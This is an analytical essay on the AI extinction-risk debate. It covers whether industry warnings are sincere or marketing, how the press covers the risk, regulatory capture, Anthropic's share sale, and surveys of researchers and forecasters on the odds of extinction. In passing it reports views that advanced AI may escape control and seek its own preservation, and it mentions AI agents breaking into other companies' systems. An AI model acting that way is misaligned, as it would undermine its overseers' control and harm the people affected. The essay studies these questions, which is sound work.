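The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He writes that until about 2023, policymakers who spoke of AI risks meant documented problems such as discrimination. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to water down the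 AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

The order of events is weak evidence that one caused the other, and the AI Act still became law in 2024. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

Both sides use Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to call for more research instead of admitting harm. The nuclear industry has always played down the chance or the size of an accident. Kayser-Bril sees the AI companies' warnings as a new trick. To the companies' defenders, the contrast suggests that announcing a danger is bad for business, since companies with dangerous products have so consistently avoided it. Critics can fairly reply that AI is different, because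 the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones its customers pay for, whereas cancer makes a cigarette less attractive to smokers.

Calo says a company might welcome the distraction because reducing bias, surveillance or energy use takes money and staff, while it can respond to a distant threat with workshops and white papers. When people ask why society cannot attend to both, he answers that money and attention are finite. That is true, but attention to extinction might displace subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to look harder at AI in general.

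Events in 2023 gave mixed support to the claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. After months of headlines about extinction, President Biden's October executive order on AI still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But at the international AI safety summit Britain hosted that November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Interest in everything about AI was also rising, so critics of present harms might have done even better without competition from the extinction warnings. Survey experiments have since tested whether the warnings distract individual readers.

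### How often the press mentions extinction

Researchers can check whether extinction has taken over the news through content analysis, which means sorting many articles into categories and counting them. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a news database for 41 keywords, looking for English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only national outlets that had a rating for political bias and downloaded 42,853 articles. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the rest. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported effects of AI and summarize each negative effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

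Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand. Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o sorted the rest. It was less reliable, putting about 15% of the hand-sorted sample into plainly wrong categories. The team reported results only for the six categories in which the model had correctly identified at least 70% of the cases.

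Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, or about 1,180. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%. The existential category also includes loss of control and wars started by AI, so the figure for extinction alone is probably lower. Articles mentioning existential risk made up about 2.8% of everything the team downloaded.

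By those counts, the press had not forgotten present harms. The counts do lend some support to one of Bender's complaints, that warnings about humanity hide environmental destruction, because environmental risks appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, with 9.1% for existential and 0.7% for environmental risks, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% in left-leaning ones. But editors might have neglected the environment anyway, and counting articles cannot show that one subject pushed out another.

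The results also depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team applied a different classification to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles. That category includes everything from a chatbot's weak safeguards to human extinction, so the 20% is a poor measure of extinction coverage. Left-leaning outlets tended to stress weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to stress extinction.

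A gloomy tone in news coverage is not a reliable sign that the warnings have had an effect, either. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two AI models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals were most common in the North American articles, 33.1% of which were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 40.8% of the same North American outlets' articles on other subjects were negative. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The method itself may account for some of that drop, because the same models judged both tone and moral, and a story about danger naturally reads as negative. The study did not count extinction separately.

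Other work provides less evidence. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database in June 2023 for articles on AI and existential risk and found over 2,000, but the number is hard to interpret without a total for all articles on AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers it studied, and cautioned against dismissing such coverage as hype. Horvathova's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* set out to identify who tells the extinction story in British news and who is missing, which depends more on close reading than on counting. The counts all end by October 2024 and cover news outlets, not social media, where Coxon's warning spread two years later.

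### Rules that favor incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

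Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but twice the annual revenue of a startup that earns $5 million. If fear of extinction persuades lawmakers to require the audit, it would force the startup to close while costing Anthropic almost nothing relative to its revenue. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, so a useful check on a company's motives is whether it supports the exemption.

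Sacks made the charge more specific in September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken of slowing down. He told them to go ahead, since they were the frontier developers, but to stop asking for anything in return. He wrote that they should not seek an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel," or an approval process to replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe had already chosen liability and that its strict liability rules would cover software from December 9. The same month, Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

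Sacks had a point about antitrust. Rivals who agree to hold back their products are doing what a cartel does, even when they do it for safety. An honest agreement would differ from a self-serving one in its details, such as whether outsiders can inspect the members and whether newcomers can join on equal terms. Later evidence goes against him on liability, at least for Anthropic, because Amodei's essay of November 30 said that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. That essay came after Sacks's attack, so it may partly be an answer to him.

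Anthropic's replies in 2025 were mild. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. The policies that the most worried people ask for provide a better reply. Krueger wants governments to stop anyone in the world from assembling the huge stocks of chips that training requires, which would hurt the leading companies most.

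### Announcing a danger and carrying on

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies are morally in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford announcing that its popular pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls the AI companies' version "doom trolling," and wrote about it in June 2026 after Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself. He argues that if the companies believe in the danger, they must stop at once and use everything they have to stop the others, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

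The comparison with Ford leaves out the companies' argument that others will build the technology anyway. Ford can end the danger from its trucks by stopping, but an AI company perhaps can't end the danger from AI that way, so a company that believes in the danger won't necessarily quit. The argument is a weaker excuse for not meeting the other half of Newport's demand, to try hard to stop everyone else. The calls for shared limits in the autumn of 2026 came years after the first warnings.

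Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary sellers of consumer products, who explain the benefits and affirm that they intend no existential harm. A reader objected in a comment on his post that oil companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. If the danger from AI is real, silence would be worse than hypocrisy. Newport can recommend silence only because he is confident, as a computer scientist, that companies can build useful AI products without moving toward catastrophe. His argument therefore rests on a view about the technology, which examining anyone's motives can't confirm.

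### Checking the fear-marketing claim against the record

The strong fear-marketing claim and the sincere-belief hypothesis lead to different predictions about what companies do in private, or when issuing warnings hurts their own interests.

| Kind of evidence | If executives warn because it pays | If executives believe the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Private speech | Little worry in private, or talk of fear as a tactic | The same worry in private, and before they had anything to sell |
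| Spending | Money for spreading fear, little for safety | Money for safety even where it slows products |
| Lobbying | Weak rules, or rules that hurt only rivals | Rules that bind the company too |
| When warnings cost money | Warnings soften or stop | Warnings continue |

Private statements suggest that the warnings are sincere, most clearly in Amodei's case. Besides the 2013 debate, Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hoped that AI organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. Nine years later, as a chief executive, he was asking for much the same thing. Also in 2017, Amodei hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on averting a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of laboratories. Some people in the room were more interested in the business. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, the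 company's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

If the warnings were a cynical tactic, staff who leave might be expected to expose it, but those Alexander lists have done the opposite. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone and that this was not a marketing stunt. Alexander chose his examples to make a case, but Marcus (2026) supports his view of the staff despite considering the forecast absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus values Coxon's posts for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

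Companies' motives are harder to judge from their spending. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought fear sold software, they might be expected to use it in their advertisements. A defender of the fear-marketing claim can answer that the warnings are meant for investors, not the customers those commercials target. Spending on computing power doesn't settle the question either, since a company would buy it whether it wanted to make money or to stay at the frontier for safety's sake. The best evidence would be the share of that computing power that goes to safety research when product teams also want it, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

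The companies have lobbied differently on regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious American attempt at binding safety rules for the most advanced AI, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition counts against a simple charge of regulatory capture, because companies trying to frighten lawmakers into regulating would be expected to support such a bill. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's sincerity, because the strong form of the fear-marketing claim predicts that companies will warn of catastrophe while resisting the available rules, although a sincere executive might have thought that this particular law was a bad one. Anthropic's record fits better with sincere belief, since Sacks blamed it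 for encouraging state regulation.

Warnings have sometimes hurt the people or companies that gave them. Clark's essay helped to make Anthropic a target of the White House in October 2025, yet Amodei still published his own long essay about the dangers the following January. Altman has been less consistent. After his stark warnings of 2015, he said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he left extinction out of an essay on AI's future in September 2024. He may have changed his mind, or grave warnings may have helped a new laboratory to find money and talent, then become a nuisance once it had customers and faced regulators. Daniel Kokotajlo, an employee, risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. His willingness to risk the money is strong evidence of what he believed, but we can infer little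 from it about OpenAI's executives.

Leaders of some richer companies have played down the danger, which also bears on whether warnings are profitable. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies such as Facebook would do harm with AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped." If talk of extinction reliably raised the value of AI companies, these large companies would have had a reason to encourage it. They may have had different interests, though, since a large company with other products has more to lose from nervous lawmakers than a young laboratory has.

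This evidence makes the strong form unlikely for Amodei and for the employees who gave up money. For Altman the evidence is mixed. Krueger's description is probably the most accurate for the industry as a whole. He told Canada's parliament that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product and want to make "tons of money," but that they are also scared of what they are building and desperate for someone to step in. The weak form remains possible, because a sincere warning can still be good for business. The obvious place to check whether it actually is good for business is the price of Anthropic's shares.

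### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic carried out the largest initial public offering on record on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after members of its staff spoke publicly of extinction. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, the Associated Press reported. A critic could argue from this that the warnings plainly did no harm and probably helped, but the sale is also consistent with a defender's argument that Anthropic succeeded in spite of them.

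The effect of the warnings on Anthropic's value is the difference between what investors paid and what they would have paid without any mention of extinction, and the second amount can't be observed. Other things investors cared about, above all Anthropic's revenue, were changing at the same time. Economists sometimes get around this problem by tracking a share price in the hours after news breaks, but in September Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on an exchange. Later price movements are no easier to interpret. The price fell below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above that level on December 4, according to *Fortune*. Amodei had published a new warning and announced a delay in training four days earlier, but a volatile new stock can move that much for many reasons.

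The warnings could raise the price by persuading investors that the products are powerful and reassuring business customers that the company is careful. They could also lower it by leading investors to expect strict laws, lawsuits or delays. A flat price could therefore mean that investors ignored the warnings, or that two large effects canceled out.

Even investors who fully believe in the risk of extinction have little reason to pay less for Anthropic than for something else. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *A* what a share in Anthropic would be worth if humanity survives, and *B* what some other investment would be worth. Both are worthless if everyone dies, so their relative value is

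(1 − *p*)*A* ÷ (1 − *p*)*B* = *A* ÷ *B*,

and *p* drops out. Suppose that a warning raises investors' estimate of *p* from 2% to 10% and also makes them think that Anthropic will earn 5% more if humanity survives. Anthropic then becomes 5% more valuable relative to everything else, although its investors are far more frightened than before. People might respond to the fear by saving less and spending more, but that would lower the price of all investments together. A high share price is therefore not a sign that the market thinks extinction unlikely.

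### Sincerity, profit and truth

Sincere belief and commercial benefit tend to go together in the AI industry, even without deceit, because people who think AI will transform the world have reason both to fear it and to build it. Those who expect little from AI have no reason to found an AI company. Investors who also believe AI will be powerful provide the money. Jacobin describes a further link, in which the risk itself becomes the justification for founding a careful company.

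Self-interest can also influence people without making them dishonest. A surgeon who earns money from operations may recommend surgery too often and believe every recommendation is right. An AI executive could likewise come to sincerely favor the view of the danger that gives their company the biggest role. Evidence that Amodei means what he says doesn't rule this out.

The arguments over motive don't settle whether the warnings are true. Marcus thinks the people who issue them are sincere but wrong, and someone else could think that Altman exaggerates for effect but that the danger is real. Settling the question takes arguments about the technology, such as the one Seymour makes in Jacobin. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so talk of AI pursuing hidden aims mistakes a regular pattern in its output for a cause. But a faulty thermostat can overheat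 a house without wanting anything, and AI agents that break into other companies' systems do damage whether or not anyone calls what drives them a goal. Seymour's objection would succeed if he showed that such patterns cannot amount to long, adaptive plans.

Motive matters to people who can't judge the technical arguments and must rely on testimony. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A reader who suspects this of every chief executive can ignore all their warnings and ask researchers who have nothing to sell.

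## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Most of what is known about AI researchers' views on extinction comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It polled 2,778 people who had recently published AI research and was then the largest survey of its kind. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of something about as bad, at 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out only in October 2025, so the figures can look newer than they are. Respondents answered before AI agents were carrying out long tasks, and occasional break-ins, on their own.

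AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon," but no full report seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026. The 2024 survey that Alexander cited in defense of the companies may be this one, since its wording is nearly the same. If so, the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance was slightly higher than in 2023. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

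### How AI Impacts asked about extinction

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published work in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 15% of those people responded. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. After a trial showed that many more people responded when paid, AI Impacts offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 15 minutes.

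AI Impacts asked nearly every respondent about extinction twice. Early in the survey, it asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would someday exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Near the end, the survey asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

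| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future progress in AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
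| AI advances causing that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The direct questions also cover permanent disempowerment, so they measure existential risk. Grace concedes this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to critics. She writes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and that some of their written comments suggest the share was low.

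The answers also varied with the question's wording in a logically inconsistent way. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader one gave 5%. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The narrower wording probably made the outcome easier to imagine by suggesting how it could happen. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

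The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. Opinion may be stable, or 5% may be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI laboratories, where an estimate of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

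A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about other harms. AI Impacts asked about half the respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh by the share who chose extreme concern. In a separate question, 55% said that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up than to slow down, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. In the terms set out earlier, most respondents thought a catastrophe on this scale possible and many wanted action on it, but fewer ranked it above more ordinary harms.

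### Why the mean is three times the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. They can differ greatly when a few answers are very high. Suppose 11 researchers give these estimates, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 10, 15, 20, 50, 70.

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 178 ÷ 11, or 16.2%. AI Impacts got the same median and mean for its broad question. Two of the answers account for 120 of the 178 points. Without them, the mean falls to 6.4% and the median stays at 5%.

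The real answers were distributed in much the same way. Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, which is too wide a spread for any single number to describe the group well.

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who has no idea which researcher to believe, and so gives each an equal chance of being right, should use the mean as their own estimate. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention has some reason to use the mean too, since the few researchers who say 50% or 70% might be right. But the mean also gives a lot of influence to anyone who types a large number without much thought.

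### What the press made of 5%

When AI Impacts first released the results in January 2024, many outlets reported the median estimate as if it were the actual probability of extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that the survey put the chance at 5%, implying that the 2,778 respondents agreed on that number. IFLScience called the 5% the mean, but the mean was more than three times as high.

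A subtler mistake concerned the 58% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Fox 32 Chicago's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* included "at least" in its headline, but the article reported that almost 58% had said there was a 5% chance. In the invented group above, seven of the 11 researchers gave at least 5%, but only two said exactly 5%, and one said 70%. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) correctly reported that a majority had put the risk at "5% or greater."

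In 2023, more than half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but they disagreed greatly about how much higher the chance was, if at all. The 5% is the median estimate, not the share of researchers who see a high chance of disaster. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and about one in ten gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

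### Who answered, and how much thought they gave it

Several researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." If other skeptics also declined, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

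With a response rate of 15%, this could matter. Let *r* be the share of people who did not answer but would have given at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share in the whole invited group is then

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *r*,

which drops below half if *r* is under about 49%. So if non-respondents were only nine percentage points less likely than respondents to give such an answer, the true median would be lower than 5%. The broader finding is much sturdier. Even if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least 5%, a third of the field would have done so.

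Grace has fairly good evidence that the gap is small. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering, but they could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, yet their median was also 5%. Those who had thought about the subject a lot had a median of 9%.

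Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people. She was partly right, as authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But 59% of the well-cited authors who did respond gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, about the same as everyone else. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

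Critics also objected to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Her answer addresses the suspicion that someone doctored the results. The critics have a better case when they argue that funding shapes which questions researchers ask and whom they invite, since a sponsor's outlook is more likely to have an effect there. Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose contributors might well have ranked the dangers differently.

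Dietterich also complained that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher expects. The question about long-run outcomes did include that assumption, but the three direct questions did not, and their medians were at least as high. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who later regretted taking part, objected that the survey did not say how extinction would come about. The loss-of-control question did suggest a mechanism, and it produced the highest estimates.

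The most damaging criticism is that respondents were guessing. Dietterich doubted that most of them were "performing a careful risk analysis," and Grace's defense strengthens his point, because it relies on people who had hardly considered the matter to show that worried researchers did not distort the results. Respondents who said 5% also may not have meant one in 20, since members of the public have given far smaller numbers when asked a differently worded question.

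Grace accepts that the figures are rough but argues that they still refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This argument succeeds, because it requires only that researchers answered honestly. She also argues that any decision about regulating or rushing a technology already depends on somebody's guess. That is a reason to use the survey when nothing better is available, but also a reason to want better evidence.

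### Two camps with different pictures of AI

Researchers with similar training give estimates of existential risk from AI as far apart as 0% and 70%. Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether their beliefs about AI and what they have read about its dangers explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at one of the conferences AI Impacts used, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew various technical terms.

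The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. They were also less eager to build it soon. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will almost automatically give a low estimate of the chance that it takes over.

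Some respondents do not fit into either camp. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek certain other things, such as its own survival, because they help it reach that goal. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may come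 more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The comparisons also involve few people. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is about four people. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample knew the vocabulary and were worried, which would produce some correlation even if learning the vocabulary had never changed anyone's mind. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it than people who dismiss the risk.

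Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned no existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. A short passage may not be enough to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Still, if experts were skeptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one of the best-known ones might be expected to have a larger effect.

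### Forecasters, safety leaders and other groups

People who understand how AI works may not be good at predicting the future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or in other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages designed to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

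The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI specialists' median was 3%, about eight times as high, and the median among specialists in existential risk generally was 4.75%. Grace and colleagues report wide uncertainty, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 10% for the AI specialists' median. Academic papers sometimes merge these groups. The introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, says that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction, but that was the AI specialists' median, not the superforecasters'.

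The organizers had hoped that months of argument, with prizes for accuracy, would bring the two sides together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this didn't happen. If the groups had disagreed mainly because each knew things the other didn't, sharing that knowledge should have narrowed the gap. The gap persisted, which suggests that they started from different assumptions about how often predictions of unprecedented disaster come true, or about what sort of thing AI is, as in Field's two camps.

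People who work on these dangers for a living give far higher estimates. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause, including nuclear war. Several attendees distinguished between the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

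Although these leaders rated the danger of AI systems seizing power highly, on average they leaned very slightly toward spending less on it. They most wanted to spend more on the threat of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Someone who gives a high estimate of existential risk therefore may not mainly fear a machine that kills everyone.

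Saeri and colleagues surveyed a broader panel of 272 experts in late 2025. In this Delphi study, panelists answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. The panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The panel was estimating something much less severe than AI Impacts was, so its figure is not necessarily more alarming. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so an event could qualify without killing anyone.

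None of these samples isolates the staff of the companies that issue the warnings. AI Impacts found the same median, 5%, among respondents in industry and in academia, which is some evidence that a commercial interest in AI does not change the estimate much. But "industry" includes many firms that are not trying to build superintelligence, and people in industry were less likely to respond. A few executives have given estimates of 10% to 25%, but these do not show what company staff believe, because the executives who speak publicly are not a representative sample.

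### How the choice of experts changes the answer

The medians, side by side, differ by a factor of more than 60.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
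| Leaders in AI safety and related fields | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

Some of the difference between the estimates comes from the questions. The outcomes get broader down the table, so the estimates would probably rise somewhat even if the same people had answered every question. The answers are also up to four years apart, and AI changed a great deal in that time. But the superforecasters and the AI specialists answered the same question at the same time, so neither the wording nor the timing explains the difference between their estimates.

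Each group has relevant expertise, but there is also reason to doubt its judgment on this question. Researchers who publish AI papers understand the technology, but most have never studied how it might go wrong. Safety specialists have studied that, but few people would choose such a career if they thought the risk was negligible, so the group surveyed included few skeptics. Superforecasters have shown good judgment, but on short-term questions that usually had precedents.

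The choice of panelists therefore determines much of a survey's result, and a journalist can honestly report different figures as the view of experts. The mean estimates were 16.2% for published researchers and 34% for safety leaders. Ignoring the differences between the questions, a panel with nine researchers for every safety leader would average 18%, while a panel with equal numbers of each would average 25%.

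The effect can be even larger when people select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' broad question for the audience of an event on the subject at Harvard University. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the published researchers. Much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, although the wording also differed slightly and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

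Language models are a poor substitute for any of these groups. Kauk asked 241 of them AI Impacts' question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. They had probably learned published estimates in training, so anyone who treats a chatbot's 10% as another expert opinion may be counting the same survey twice.

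### Estimates without a track record

The usual way to choose between forecasters is to check whether they are calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A weather forecaster can show this within a year because each day tests a new forecast. Forecasters can't show it for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

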